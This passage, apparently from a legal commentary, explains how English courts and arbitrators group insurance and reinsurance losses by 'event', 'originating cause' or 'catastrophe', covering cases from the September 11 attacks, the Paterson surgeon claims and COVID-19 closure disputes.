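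The case for one event was strongest on intention, because al-Qaeda had organised and paid for all the hijackings as a single plot. The arbitrators accepted that there was one plot, but followed the rule from Dawson's Field that a plan is not an event. They thought the losses could have been combined because of the plot if the clause had referred to an originating cause. They explained the American ruling on WilProp in the same way, since the WilProp definition covered losses indirectly attributable to one cause.

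Aioi's barrister, Michael Crane, conceded that a conspiracy could not be an event, but argued that the attack on the World Trade Center was one and that both crashes arose out of it. This is a better argument, because Kerr had accepted at Dawson's Field that carrying out a plan can be an event. But there the hijackers had blown up three parked aircraft in one operation. One decision lay behind the September 11 hijackings, but a separate team carried out each one, and any team could have failed without stopping the others. One did fail, when passengers on United Flight 93 fought back and the aircraft crashed in a field in Pennsylvania.

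The arbitrators also checked their answer against the other two flights. Nobody had suggested that all four hijackings were one event, and the arbitrators thought it would be strange to count the Pentagon and Pennsylvania crashes separately while merging the two in New York. This check seems weaker than the rest of their reasoning, because the towers stood side by side and the Pentagon is in another state. Someone could consistently merge the New York crashes and count the others separately.

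Field dismissed the appeal. Crane had pointed out that the treaties paid only after an aviation catastrophe costing the market at least $200m, and argued that "event" should have a correspondingly broad meaning, as "occurrence" had in the war policy on the Kuwait Airways fleet. Field was satisfied that the arbitrators had considered the wording and purpose of the treaties. He also wrote that the time of the second impact "was not related to" the time of the first. That is hard to accept literally, since the hijackers had planned to seize the flights within minutes of each other. He probably meant that neither crash caused the other, which is true but less relevant to whether both belonged to one event.

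The arbitrators had relied on the official 9/11 Commission's 2004 report for their facts, so their informed observer knew things that nobody outside the plot could have known on the day. Mr Justice Butcher questioned this use of hindsight in *Stonegate Pub Co Ltd v MS Amlin Corp Member Ltd and ors* (2022), a dispute over insurance for lost business income. He thought it very artificial to imagine someone judging at the time of the loss with knowledge that took years to gather. Because that kind of insurance has to pay quickly, he limited the observer to what a reasonable policyholder would know shortly after the losses began, unless there were exceptional circumstances. Reinsurers can usually wait longer for the facts, and he did not say that the arbitrators in *Aioi* had been wrong.

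### Losses further from the crashes

The attacks also caused losses far from the aircraft and the towers. Silversea owned four luxury cruise ships and had insured itself against losing income because of terrorist activity. Passengers cancelled after September 11, and Silversea made a claim. Insurance Law Monthly's *Business interruption I* described the first ruling on the claim, in 2003, as apparently the only English case up to then on insurers' liability for the attacks. Lloyd's Rep IR's *IF P&C Insurance Ltd (Publ) v Silversea Cruises Ltd* (2004) lists the questions on appeal, including whether terrorism or the US State Department's warnings had caused the loss of future bookings, and whether Silversea could recover only a single limit.

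The Court of Appeal held that the limit applied to all the ships together for the whole year, so Silversea could not claim a separate limit for each ship. If the limit had applied separately to each event, the parties might have had to decide whether to count attacks, warnings or ships.

*Simmonds v Gammell* (2016) also concerned losses from the attack on the towers. About 10,000 police officers, firefighters, rescuers and construction workers said that dust at the site had damaged their health and that the Port Authority had negligently failed to protect them. Other claims came from people struck or trapped by debris. A Lloyd's syndicate that insured the Port Authority had a reinsurance treaty that paid up to $1.5m above the first $1m of losses "arising from one event". Unlike the reinsured in *Aioi*, the syndicate needed to combine its losses, because the respiratory claims exceeded the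 deductible only when grouped.

The reinsurer argued that the respiratory claims were linked by the Port Authority's failure to provide equipment and training, that this failure was a continuing state of affairs, not an event, and that the attacks were too remote. Two of the three arbitrators disagreed and grouped the claims under the attacks. In *9/11 Reinsurance Aggregation*, Burns, who was the syndicate's barrister, reports that the judge, Sir Jeremy Cooke, thought it "obvious" that the dust came from the attack and the destruction of the buildings. The event did not have to involve the Port Authority's negligence, so long as there was a significant link between the attacks and the injuries.

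The clean-up continued long after the attacks, but that did not matter either. HSF Kramer's *WTC and aggregation* (2016) explains that the arbitrators had found no new phase of the work that would separate injuries on the day from later ones, and Cooke did not disturb that finding. The parties disputed whether to group the claims under the attacks or the negligence, not whether the attacks were one event or two. Treating the attacks as two events would have meant working out which tower's dust each worker had breathed.

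Cooke also approved of the arbitrators asking whether there would have been any claims but for the attacks. On its own, that test is too broad, because it would also have grouped the British Airways aircraft at Kuwait airport with the others. *Simmonds* makes more sense if it rests on the attacks having produced the dust that made people ill, a much closer connection than the one between the invasion and the loss of that aircraft.

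The reinsurer might have done better under New York law. In the property litigation, Walker had said that courts dealing with liability insurance need not look further back than the policyholder's negligence. The reinsurer wanted Cooke to take a similar approach, and he refused. The reinsurer's argument also depended on the word "event". If the treaty had grouped losses by originating cause, the respiratory claims could have been grouped together under the Port Authority's continuing failure to protect the workers, and the reinsurer would have had much less to gain by pointing to that failure.

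## When losses share a cause rather than an event

Grouping losses by cause usually combines more of them than grouping by event, because a cause doesn't have to happen at a particular time and place. Lord Mustill wrote in *Axa v Field* that a cause "can be a continuing state of affairs" or "the absence of something happening". In *Countrywide v Marshall* (2002), Mr Justice Morison described an event as what happened and a cause as why it happened.

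Both ideas mattered in a dispute over cranes that a customer had stored at the Port of Sunderland. Thieves and vandals damaged them gradually, over 18 months according to CMS's *Reinsurance* and about three years according to William. The culprits were probably different people acting independently, so a contract that grouped losses by event would have treated each theft separately. But the port's insurance and its insurer's reinsurance both grouped losses "consequent on or attributable to one source or original cause". In *Municipal Mutual v Sea* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that the port's lack of an adequate system for protecting the goods was such a cause, so all the losses within a policy period were grouped together.

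Courts treat "originating cause", "original cause" and "source" as the same thing. They don't look for the proximate cause, and the cause they identify need not be the only one. The link between cause and loss can therefore be looser than the significant link that *Scott* requires for an event. Sometimes it makes no difference whether a policy says "cause" or "event". If one explosion wrecks ten shops, for example, the explosion is both the event and the cause.

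### Three underwriters with the same mistake

*Cox v Bankside* (1995) concerned the insurance side of the dispute in *Axa v Field*. The three negligent underwriters had all misunderstood their business in the same way, and counsel argued that this shared misunderstanding was a single originating cause. Mr Justice Phillips called the reasoning fallacious. In his view, one person's misunderstanding could be the single cause of all the negligent acts it led to, but when three people each made the same mistake, there were three causes.

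One of the underwriters had failed to monitor how his risks were building up, failed to estimate his exposure competently and misunderstood the nature of the business. Phillips treated these failings as one negligent approach to underwriting and didn't divide the losses any further.

In *Axa v Field*, the House of Lords had to decide whether this count bound the reinsurers, whose treaty used the word "event". Phillips had written of "the single event or originating cause" as though the terms were interchangeable. The Lords held that they were not, so the count did not bind the reinsurers. The "blind spot" in *Caudle v Sharp* was much the same as the misunderstandings in *Cox*, so it could probably have been an originating cause even though it was not an event.

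### One surgeon and 750 patients

The 2018 ruling against the hospital company Spire left open whether all the claims against it had one original cause. That question reached the Court of Appeal in *Spire Healthcare Limited v Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance Limited* (2022).

The claims came from about 750 former patients of Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon who worked for a public hospital trust and also operated at two of Spire's private hospitals. Over some 14 years he harmed patients in two ways, and a few suffered both. In some patients who needed a mastectomy, he left breast tissue behind, putting them at risk of the cancer returning. Nobody ever adequately explained why he did this. For others he falsified test results and then performed operations they did not need, apparently for the fees.

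Spire paid out just over £37m, including its own defence costs. The policy grouped claims "consequent on or attributable to one source or original cause". The insurer argued that there was one cause and that it owed £10m, while Spire argued that the two kinds of mistreatment were separate causes and that it was owed £20m. The trial judge agreed with Spire, largely because he thought Paterson's motives had differed between the two.

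The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the judge's decision. Lady Justice Andrews said that he had looked for differences between the claims, and for a "single effective cause", when he should have looked for something that united them. Neither Paterson's motives nor whether the patients had needed surgery had any bearing on Spire's liability to them. She compared Paterson to an orthopaedic surgeon who misses one patient's fracture, botches another's operation and gives the wrong aftercare instructions for a third. In all three cases, the hospital is liable because it engaged an incompetent surgeon or failed to supervise him.

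Andrews named four possible unifying factors: Paterson himself, his dishonesty, his practice of operating without informed consent, and his disregard for his patients' welfare. Any of them would be enough, alone or combined. All four concerned Paterson, although the policy did not cover him and the insurer had accepted liability because of failings by Spire and its staff. The original cause can therefore be wrongdoing by someone other than the insured, just as the September 11 attacks could be the event behind claims that the Port Authority had been negligent.

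### Related acts and related transactions

Banks and professional firms often have policies that group claims by related acts or transactions. These clauses can be much narrower than they sound. In *Countrywide*, Mr Justice Morison accepted that poor training of sales staff was the original cause of a large number of pension mis-selling claims. A year later, the banks in *Lloyds TSB* made a similar argument about their own staff, but it failed because their policy grouped claims only if they resulted from "any single act or omission (or related series of acts or omissions)".

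The banks argued that they had one claim, while their insurer counted about 22,000. According to CMS, the banks won at trial and in the Court of Appeal before they lost. The trial judge held that management's failure to train the sales staff was a single omission. The Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning because a failure to train staff could not itself make the banks liable to customers, so the claims resulted from the bad advice each customer received. It still grouped the claims under the words in brackets, since the pieces of bad advice were nearly identical and had a common origin.

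The House of Lords rejected both arguments. Each claim came from a separate breach of the selling rules, and the banks had failed to ensure proper training as many times as their staff had failed to give proper advice. Lord Hoffmann thought that a "related series" had to be acts or omissions that together produced each claim. If a bank sent every customer a misleading brochure and then failed to send a correction, the two lapses might together produce every claim. But one customer's loss had nothing to do with what a salesman had told another. Lord Hobhouse would have gone somewhat further and grouped claims from people who had bought a pension relying on the same misleading document. The other three judges did not choose between the two views.

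Lord Nicholls admitted that the lower courts' conclusion had "considerable attraction", but it would have let the words in brackets undo the narrow rule before them. Devereux Chambers contrasts this clause with the Sunderland clause, which allowed the court to look behind the proximate cause.

After the ruling, insurers pressed the Law Society for a wider clause in solicitors' policies. In 2005 it agreed that insurers could also group claims arising from "similar acts or omissions in a series of related matters or transactions". The UK Supreme Court had to interpret those words in *Woodman*, a case involving 214 people who had invested in the developments in Turkey and Morocco. By then nobody disputed that the solicitors' alleged failings were similar, but the parties disagreed about whether the transactions were related.

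The trial judge held that none of the transactions were related, so the £3m limit applied to each investor's claim separately. He thought that transactions were related only if they depended on each other. The Court of Appeal found that test too strict and required an "intrinsic" relationship instead, but Lord Toulson could not see what that word added.

Toulson required a real connection between the transactions, beyond similarity. Investors in the same development were connected because their money was meant to pay for a single project and a single trust held the security for all of them. He held that the striking resemblance between the two developments wasn't enough to connect investors in one with investors in the other. The same group of companies was behind both developments, and their legal structure was much the same, but they were on different sites and had different trusts.

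Some investors had moved their money from the Turkish project to the Moroccan one. Toulson thought that such an investor's two claims would be related, though he had heard no argument on the point. He did not see why this should affect investors who had not switched. Otherwise a few investors who switched could have merged the two groups of claims and halved the cover available to everyone.

He also said that a court should look at the transactions objectively and "in the round", without adopting either side's viewpoint. Under the unities test, by contrast, the court takes the viewpoint of an observer in the insured's position.

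### Batch clauses

Liability policies for manufacturers often contain a batch clause, which treats all injuries from one defect or one production run as a single occurrence. Many batch clauses also date all the injuries to the first one, so injuries that a defect causes over several years fall under a single year's policy.

The choice between defect and production run can matter a great deal. Suppose a badly designed thermostat makes a company's kettles overheat, and 400 customers suffer injuries costing $50,000 each. The kettles came from five production runs, with 80 injuries from each. The policy has a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $10m per occurrence, with no annual limit.

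If every injury is a separate occurrence, the insurer pays nothing. If the clause groups injuries by defect, there is one loss of $20m and the insurer pays its $10m limit. If the clause groups them by production run, there are five losses of $4m, and the insurer pays $3.9m for each, or $19.5m in total. If instead the thermostats were sound but one run of kettles had two unrelated faults, a clause based on production runs would group the injuries into one loss, and a clause based on defects would split them into two.

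A batch clause gives a manufacturer much of what it might get under the American cause test, with less risk that a court will count the events differently. It can also replace New York's unfortunate-event test. Software, or an AI model with a built-in flaw, may have no production run, so a batch clause for it would probably have to refer to the defect.

### A decision not to build a temporary roof

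*Sky UK Limited & Anor v Riverstone Managing Agency Limited & Ors* (2024), a Court of Appeal case, also arose from defective design, under a policy that used the narrower word "event". The broadcaster Sky and the contractor Mace had insured a building project against physical damage. Water got into the timber cassettes that made up the roof, mostly during construction. Sky had chosen a deductible of "GBP 150,000 any one event" for damage caused by defective design.

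The insurers argued that the event was the damage, so each damaged cassette was a separate event. Gatehouse Chambers' *Sky and Mace successful in major Court of Appeal decision* reports that this would have meant up to 472 deductibles, totalling £70.8m. Sky and Mace said there was only one event. The trial judge agreed and identified it as the decision not to use a temporary roof during construction.

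The Court of Appeal upheld both parts of his ruling. Lord Justice Popplewell noted that the insurance market had long used "any one event" to group losses by their cause. The policy offered a standard deductible of £10,000 for "each and every loss", and Sky had been free to keep it. If the £150,000 deductible also applied to every loss, nobody would choose it. On the insurers' count, 472 standard deductibles would have come to only £4.72m. Popplewell added that a single design defect might cause damage over many years and in many places, and that the parties were unlikely to have wanted a new £150,000 deductible each time.

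The event was therefore a particular decision, not the water damage or the defective design in general. Popplewell "unhesitatingly" rejected the insurers' argument that a decision could not be an event, although a judge had said the same in the dispute over railway speed restrictions, and William's 2021 book lists decisions among the things that courts had refused to call events. He adopted Butcher's reasoning in *Stonegate* that a company's board passes a resolution at a particular time and place. Losses usually follow only when somebody carries out the decision, but they may still be closely enough connected to it.

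A party that can point to such a meeting may now be able to group losses that courts would previously have kept apart. *Sky* was a limited test of this, however. The insurers had not disputed at trial when, how or by whom the decision was made, so neither court examined in detail whether it satisfied the unities.

### How broadly can a cause be described?

If a cause can be a state of affairs, a party that wants losses grouped may only need to describe the cause broadly enough. For example, a bank could blame thousands of unrelated errors on its poor culture. William reports that the insurance scholar Rob Merkin suggested New Zealand's susceptibility to earthquakes could be an originating cause, which might group losses from earthquakes years apart.

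Courts will group losses under one original cause only if each loss has a causal link to it that is not too remote. In *Spire*, Andrews said that courts should not go back to causes that give "no meaningful explanation for what has happened". In *Cultural Foundation v Beazley Furlonge* (2018), an architecture firm faced some claims because negligent engineering had made a building unsafe, and others because its drawings left out details the builders needed, which only raised costs. The insurers wanted to group all the claims under "poor initial design", but the judge held that this description was too vague to be useful.

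That decision is hard to reconcile with *Spire*, where the orthopaedic surgeon made three different kinds of mistake and the unifying factor was his incompetence. His incompetence seems no more specific than "poor initial design". Andrews thought the distinction in *Cultural Foundation* was understandable on its facts and said it laid down no wider principle. The best distinction may be that one person's incompetence can explain all his mistakes, whereas "poor design" may only be a label for several people's mistakes. This would fit *Cox*, where the underwriters' identical errors did not amount to one cause.

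*Cox* also suggests how courts might treat training and culture. In *American Centennial v INSCO* (1996), the judge thought that if several people reached the same misunderstanding by discussing it, their discussions might be a single originating cause. A training course that gave every salesman the same bad advice would be a similar common origin. "Poor culture" would be harder to defend as a single cause without evidence that something specific, such as a sales target, had led each employee to make the mistake, because without that evidence the phrase only describes many employees behaving badly.

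The Principles of Reinsurance Contract Law, a set of model rules that William worked on, add a requirement of reasonable foreseeability when losses are grouped by cause. This could exclude some improbable chains of causes, but it might not help with Merkin's example, because earthquakes are foreseeable in a country prone to them.

Choosing between two informative descriptions of the cause is harder. Andrews didn't have to choose, because all four of her unifying factors gave the same count. But suppose Spire had used two rogue surgeons who had never met. If the cause is each surgeon's disregard for his patients, there are two causes, as in *Cox*, and Spire can collect up to £20m. If the cause is Spire's failure to supervise its surgeons, there is one, as with the port's poor security at Sunderland, and the limit is £10m. The parties can avoid this argument by saying in the contract which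 kind of cause counts, as a batch clause does when it refers to a single defect.

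## COVID-19: closure orders, catastrophes and time limits

After March 2020, English courts had to apply contracts that rarely said what would count as one event in a pandemic. COVID-19 doesn't fit Lord Mustill's description of an event well, because it spread for months through separate infections. Depending on the wording, judges have treated a single patient's illness, a government decision or the whole national outbreak as one event.

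### How many infections can cause one loss

When the British Government restricted public life in March 2020, thousands of businesses claimed on business interruption policies, which replace lost income. Insurers refused many claims. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers, brought a test case against eight insurers on the policyholders' behalf, using 21 sample policies. The UK Supreme Court decided the case in 2021, as *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others*.

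Many of the policies had a disease clause, which typically covered income lost because of an occurrence of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the business. The insurers said that each person's illness was a separate occurrence, so the clause covered only the effects of illnesses within that distance. They then argued that none of those illnesses had caused anybody's loss, because the Government had reacted to the outbreak across the country and would have imposed the same restrictions even if the area around any one business had been free of the disease.

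Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt, who wrote the main judgment, agreed with the insurers that under the wording each patient's illness was a separate occurrence, because it fits Lord Mustill's description. But they rejected the insurers' argument about causation, and the policyholders largely won.

The insurers had relied on the "but for" test, under which one thing causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. The judges accepted that this usually works as a minimum requirement. Its more common fault is that it counts too many things as causes. For example, cargo lost in a shipwreck would have been safe if the ship had never been built. Occasionally, though, the test excludes something that is plainly a cause. If two hunters shoot a hiker at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, the test implies that neither hunter caused his death.

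Each of those bullets was enough to kill the hiker, whereas no single infection would have closed the country. The judges therefore adapted an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen could have done it. No single push was necessary or sufficient, but it would be absurd to say that no one caused the fall. The judges applied the same reasoning to the infections. Because the Government had acted on information about all the cases in the country, each case that had occurred by the time it acted was an equal cause of its decision.

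This is harder to accept for 200,000 causes than for twenty. Some scholars would disregard a trivial contribution, such as a match added to a raging forest fire. The UK Supreme Court did not settle the general question, because it thought that what mattered in insurance was which risk the insurer had agreed to cover. Insurers and their customers knew that infectious diseases spread, and that an outbreak serious enough to close a business was unlikely to stay within 25 miles of it. They could not sensibly have meant illnesses outside that radius to cancel the cover for illnesses inside it.

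Michael Crane, the barrister who had argued for the reinsurer in *Aioi v Heraldglen*, proposed a fallback test for one of the insurers: weigh all the infections inside the circle against all those outside. Policyholders would almost always have lost on that test. The judges asked what share would be enough, and found nothing in the policies to help them choose between 50%, 40% and 30%. The test would also have required working out where every patient had fallen ill. And a loss caused by a national restriction could not be divided among the patients who had prompted it, so a policyholder had to recover for all of it or none. The judges held that one case inside the circle was enough, provided it came before the restriction.

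This left the 25-mile limit with little practical effect. Each circle covers almost 2,000 square miles, and about twenty of them would cover more or less all of England. An insurer that thought it had sold local cover had some reason to feel aggrieved, but it could have excluded losses that disease elsewhere helped cause. If a policy covers one of two equally important causes and expressly excludes the other, English courts generally apply the exclusion. If the policy merely fails to mention the other cause, the insurer pays. In a 1987 case, an insurer had to pay for a yacht that sank through a combination of rough seas, which the policy covered, and bad design, which it neither covered nor excluded.

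The UK Supreme Court also changed how insurers calculate these losses by overruling an earlier decision about a hotel in New Orleans. A hurricane had damaged the hotel and much of the city. Arbitrators, and then a judge, accepted that the hotel's policy did not cover income it would have lost anyway because of the damage to the city. On that reasoning, a pub closed by a COVID restriction might recover very little, since the pandemic would have kept customers away even if the pub had stayed open. According to the court's summary of *Arch*, Leggatt had been one of the arbitrators in the hotel case and Hamblen had been the judge.

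*Arch* was about whether policies covered the losses, and its reasoning doesn't transfer easily to grouping them. On that reasoning, an infection in London contributed to the national restrictions and so to closures in Cornwall and Cumbria. If that were enough for grouping, an insurer could group every closure in the country on the basis of one patient's infection. The significant link that *Scott* requires should rule that out. In the disputes that followed, the parties mostly looked to government actions for the event.

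### When a government measure is an event

*Stonegate*, which Mr Justice Butcher decided in 2022, concerned 760 pubs. Their operator's policy paid up to £2.5m for losses connected with "a single occurrence". The claims far exceeded that, so the insurers wanted to group them. According to the Commercial Court in *WRBC*, Butcher accepted two of the occurrences they proposed. One was the Government's decision, at an emergency committee meeting on 16 March 2020, to advise the public to avoid pubs, restaurants and clubs. The other was the instruction on 20 March to close and not reopen the next day. Butcher thought a company with pubs all over the country would see the 16 March decision as one matter affecting its whole business, rather than a separate matter for each pub.

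The insurers also wanted to treat everything the Government announced between 16 and 26 March as one occurrence. They relied on the first ruling in *Silversea*, where the judge had treated months of official American warnings after September 11 as a single occurrence. Butcher distinguished that case because the American warnings had repeated a consistent message about one attack, while the British measures grew more severe as the pandemic developed, and each was important in its own right. He accepted that it could be relevant if it was difficult to tell which measure had caused a loss, but not that this always made two measures one occurrence.

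Treating the measures as separate occurrences may have helped the pub company less than it seems. Butcher pointed out that many losses from the closure of 20 March might also have arisen from the advice of 16 March. If so, they were part of the earlier occurrence and fell under its limit.

In *Greggs*, a case about a chain of bakeries, Butcher held that a government measure was not a new occurrence if it merely continued existing restrictions or changed them trivially. Otherwise, the number of occurrences might have depended on how often ministers reissued the same regulations. He also held that relaxing the restrictions was not a new occurrence, since a relaxation should reduce losses. The Court of Appeal called his reasoning "clearly right" in *Various Eateries* (2024), a case brought by a restaurant company. Pegden reports in *Court of Appeal say no change in approach to aggregation* that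 the court dismissed appeals by both the policyholder and the insurers.

It can be hard to tell a new measure from a continuation of an earlier one. On 23 March the Prime Minister told people in England to stay at home, and on 26 March regulations gave the lockdown legal force. In *WRBC* the Commercial Court understood *Stonegate* to treat the announcement and the regulations as separate occurrences, although the regulations seem close to a continuation, at least for a business that had already shut because of the announcement. The distinction matters less when an earlier measure had already caused the loss.

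### Was the event the conference or the ban?

The dispute in *WRBC* over 174 cancelled gatherings arose because "event" can mean either something that causes a loss or an occasion that people attend. The insurer WRBC's treaties grouped losses "arising out of one event", but defined "Any One Event" for this class of business as any one conference, exhibition or convention. The reinsurers argued that this definition applied to the grouping clause, so each cancelled conference was a separate event. Their strongest argument was that the definition would otherwise have almost no effect.

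Mr Justice Waksman agreed with WRBC that the event was whatever had caused the cancellations. "Arising out of one event" is a familiar phrase for grouping losses by cause, as "any one event" was in *Sky*. The clause applied to six classes of business, and even the reinsurers accepted that "event" meant a cause in the other five. Their definition didn't fit all of this class either, because the class also included some life cover and insurance for prizes. Waksman was not much troubled that his reading gave the definition little effect, since people often assemble insurance contracts from older ones without making the language consistent.

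Another clause dealt with losses that affected several classes of business at once, and it plainly grouped them by cause. The reinsurers suggested that only one cancelled conference could be included in such a group, which Waksman thought made no sense. If a storm damaged an art collection and stopped ten conferences, their reading would let WRBC combine the art loss with only one of the conference losses.

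The reinsurers' reading would also have made much of the cover useless for conferences. The lowest layer paid up to $7.5m above the $1m deductible, and the two higher layers, of $20m and $45m, both started at $8.5m. Only two of the 174 losses were above $8.5m. The parties had included WRBC's income from this class when they calculated the premiums for the higher layers, and it would have been odd to charge for cover that even a pandemic would rarely trigger.

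This also helps explain the gap between the two sides' figures. With four reinstatements, the lowest layer could pay $7.5m five times, or $37.5m in all, which was the reinsurers' first figure for the claim. So on their count, the 40 losses above the deductible probably used up the lowest layer and barely affected the others. Grouping the losses by jurisdiction made each group large enough to reach the higher layers, and brought WRBC's total to about $177m. Both figures are for the whole reinsurance market. Some reinsurers had settled, and those still defending the claim had a 55.5% share.

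WRBC had presented its losses by cause before. In 2018 its brokers gave the reinsurers a loss record that included a figure of more than $3.6m for Hurricane Irma. That figure combined a cancelled surf show, which was the largest part, with other losses from the same storm. Waksman found that this history supported his reading, though he thought the reading was clear without it.

HFW's *High Court considers meaning of ‘event’ in contingency excess of loss reinsurance* points out that neither side argued that the event was the pandemic or the original outbreak in Wuhan. WRBC had a good reason not to, because if all 174 losses had arisen from one event, the three layers could have paid no more than $72.5m for the whole market. For the reinsurers, one worldwide event would have been better than seven large ones but worse than 174 small ones. A pandemic lasting many months is also closer to a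 continuing state of affairs than to an event.

### Three measures in California

WRBC still had to show that the losses in each jurisdiction could be combined. Its preferred argument was that several measures in quick succession made up a single event. In California it relied on three measures from March 2020. The table shows how many of the 31 Californian losses Waksman attributed to each.

| Date | Measure | Losses attributed to it |
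|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The governor proclaimed a state of emergency | 0 |
| 11 March | The governor announced that non-essential gatherings of more than 250 people should not go ahead | 25 |
| 16 March | The health department said that no non-essential gathering should go ahead | 4 |
| None | Waksman disallowed the claim | 2 |

Waksman followed *Stonegate* and held that the three measures were not one event. They came within twelve days but did different things. The proclamation was general, the announcement of 11 March affected only large gatherings, and the statement of 16 March affected small ones too. One loss came from a design forum for about 113 people at Californian wineries, which the announcement of 11 March would have allowed but the statement of 16 March did not. Waksman didn't rule out that several measures could form one event, and said it depended on what they were and how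 they fitted together.

The reinsurers argued that the cause of each cancellation was the measure immediately before it. That would have created more groups, with more deductibles, because organisers went on cancelling for over a year while California kept changing its rules. Waksman rejected this as well. If the first measure already made a gathering impossible, it remained a cause even when later measures continued the restriction, tightened it, or relaxed it but still banned the gathering.

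The organisers of an international science fair for 1,800 people, for example, cancelled it on 23 March 2020, apparently because an order of 19 March prevented them from meeting to plan it. Waksman treated the governor's announcement of 11 March as an effective cause because it had already made the fair impossible. He did the same for a swimwear trade show planned for July 2021, although its organisers did not cancel until 17 May 2021, fourteen months after the announcement. California was lifting restrictions by then, but not yet for a gathering of that size.

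The announcement would fail a strict "but for" test in both cases, because the statement of 16 March would have stopped them anyway. But an event need not be the only cause of a loss. As in *Arch*, a measure could be a cause even if the loss would have happened without it.

When several measures were effective causes, Waksman generally grouped the loss under the earliest. In England this was the decision of 16 March 2020 against mass gatherings and other unnecessary social contact. He attributed all 20 English losses to it, including those from Wimbledon, a series of horse trials and a business conference planned for December. Grouping the losses this way helped WRBC by reducing the number of deductibles, but in *Stonegate* it could help the insurers.

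Waksman's attributions are not entirely consistent. He attributed the loss of an activewear trade show in California, which expected 1,600 people in August 2020, to the statement of 16 March. He attributed the loss of the following summer's show, which expected about the same number, to the announcement of 11 March. Both shows expected far more people than the 250-person limit allowed, so the earlier announcement should have been an effective cause of both losses.

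### Cancelling before the ban

Some organisers had cancelled before any restriction applied to them. WRBC argued that once a government had declared an emergency, restrictions were inevitable, so a ban could be the cause of a cancellation that came shortly before it. It relied on a 1941 case in which a ship's crew had closed the ventilators to keep out the sea during a storm, and the cargo of rice overheated. The court held that the storm had caused the damage, although no seawater had touched the rice.

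Waksman thought the comparison failed because the ship was already in the storm, whereas the organisers had acted before there was any ban. He also thought "arising out of" suggested that the event had to come first, as *Caudle v Sharp* required. He would have accepted an announcement that a ban would start in two days, but a declaration of emergency did not specify what restrictions would follow.

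One of the two disallowed Californian claims came from a scout organisation that stopped its camps on 11 March 2020. The governor's announcement came the same day, but WRBC could not show that any camp would have had more than 250 people. The ruling is hard on an insurer whose customers acted early, since the camps would have become impossible five days later anyway. But the opposite ruling would let an insurer group a cautious organiser's decision under a measure that nobody had yet announced.

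The other disallowed claim involved a meeting of blood banks planned for October 2021. By the time the organisers cancelled, California was about to allow gatherings of that size if everyone attending was vaccinated or had tested negative. The organisers gave other reasons for cancelling, including that attendees were health workers whose patients might need them. Waksman held that the old restriction was no longer an effective cause. An early measure can therefore remain a cause for a long time, but only while it still prevents the gathering.

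7KBW's *WRBC Corporate Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited* reports that Waksman grouped most of the losses in each jurisdiction under that jurisdiction's first restriction on large gatherings. WRBC lost its argument that several measures were one event, but it still recovered about $49.5m of the about $61m it had sought from the remaining reinsurers, plus $23.8m in interest for late payment. The $61m was net of deductibles, extra premiums and what those reinsurers had already paid. HFW reported at the end of June 2026 that one side had filed an appeal.

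### Whether an outbreak can be a catastrophe

Some property reinsurance treaties group losses by "catastrophe", a word that no English court had interpreted until insurers of children's nurseries claimed on their reinsurance for pandemic losses. Covéa had insured many nurseries against having to close, even if their buildings were undamaged. The nurseries had to close on 20 March 2020 and stayed closed until July. Covéa paid their claims and sought about £69.3m from its reinsurer, UnipolSai. Another insurer, Markel, had a very similar dispute with General Re. Fenchurch Law's *Covid "Catastrophe" Triggers BI Reinsurance* reports that the two insurers together paid policyholders more than £100m.

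Both disputes went to arbitration first. Mr Justice Foxton decided the appeals together in February 2024, as *UnipolSai v Covéa* and *Markel v General Re*. Markel's case then settled, but UnipolSai took its case to the Court of Appeal, which ruled for Covéa in September 2024.

Covéa's treaty paid for each "Loss Occurrence" above £10m. Menzies (2024), in *Landmark Commercial Court decision on COVID-19 BI loss aggregation*, explains that almost all excess-of-loss treaties have a loss occurrence clause, and that the first part of the clause only groups losses. In Covéa's treaty, that part combined all individual losses "arising out of and directly occasioned by one catastrophe", and the second part set time limits.

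UnipolSai argued that a catastrophe was a kind of event, and had to be sudden, violent and damaging to property. It said COVID-19 was an ongoing state of affairs. This was a reasonable objection, because people usually associate property reinsurance with hurricanes, earthquakes and floods. If the treaty had grouped losses by "event", UnipolSai might well have won.

HFW's *Reinsurance “catastrophes” and “hours clauses”* explains that Foxton rejected all three requirements. A catastrophe did not have to cause or be capable of causing physical damage, be sudden and violent, or satisfy Lord Mustill's description of an event. If the unities applied at all, courts should apply them very generously.

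Foxton set some limits on what counted as a catastrophe in this treaty, without offering a complete definition. A catastrophe had to be able to cause the individual losses directly. It had to be a coherent and identifiable happening, and something more than the size of the losses had to make it catastrophic. It should also be possible to say roughly when it began and ended, and things should have become much worse than they were before it. These conditions would exclude a run of unrelated fires in a bad year, whatever their total cost to an insurer.

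He agreed with the arbitrators that the outbreak in the United Kingdom just before the nurseries closed met these conditions. He added that even if a catastrophe did have to be sudden, the exponential growth in infections that March could qualify. People could not see the virus spreading, but reported cases rose steeply within weeks.

The Court of Appeal found no legal error in this. 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024) sets out the court's reasons. The treaty did not use "event" to define a catastrophe, dictionaries allowed a wider meaning, and nobody had challenged expert evidence that business interruption cover included closures without physical damage. The court also treated the arbitrators' finding as a matter of evaluation, so it could not substitute its own view. The decision therefore establishes that an outbreak can be a catastrophe, but arbitrators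 with different evidence or a different treaty could find that another outbreak was not one.

Foxton read "catastrophe" as wider than "event" but narrower than "originating cause". On that reading, it can include an outbreak that developed over weeks, but not any background condition that helps explain the losses.

### What an hours clause limits

The treaty's hours clause limited each Loss Occurrence to a fixed period, from 72 to 504 hours for perils such as hurricanes, earthquakes and floods, and 168 hours (one week) for any peril it did not list. UnipolSai also argued that, even if the outbreak was a catastrophe, Covéa could group only the income lost in the first week, because a closed nursery lost income day by day.

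This would have removed most, and perhaps all, of Covéa's claim. The nurseries were closed for more than fourteen weeks. Spread evenly over that time, £69.3m is less than £5m a week, about half the deductible.

The Court of Appeal asked instead when each "individual loss" first occurred. It held that a nursery's loss occurred when the insured peril first affected the premises, which was the day the nursery had to close. The income lost over the following months was part of that same loss. CPB Law's *Reinsurance Round Up September 2025* (2025) explains that an insurer can group all losses that first arise within the 168 hours, including their later effects, even after that period ends.

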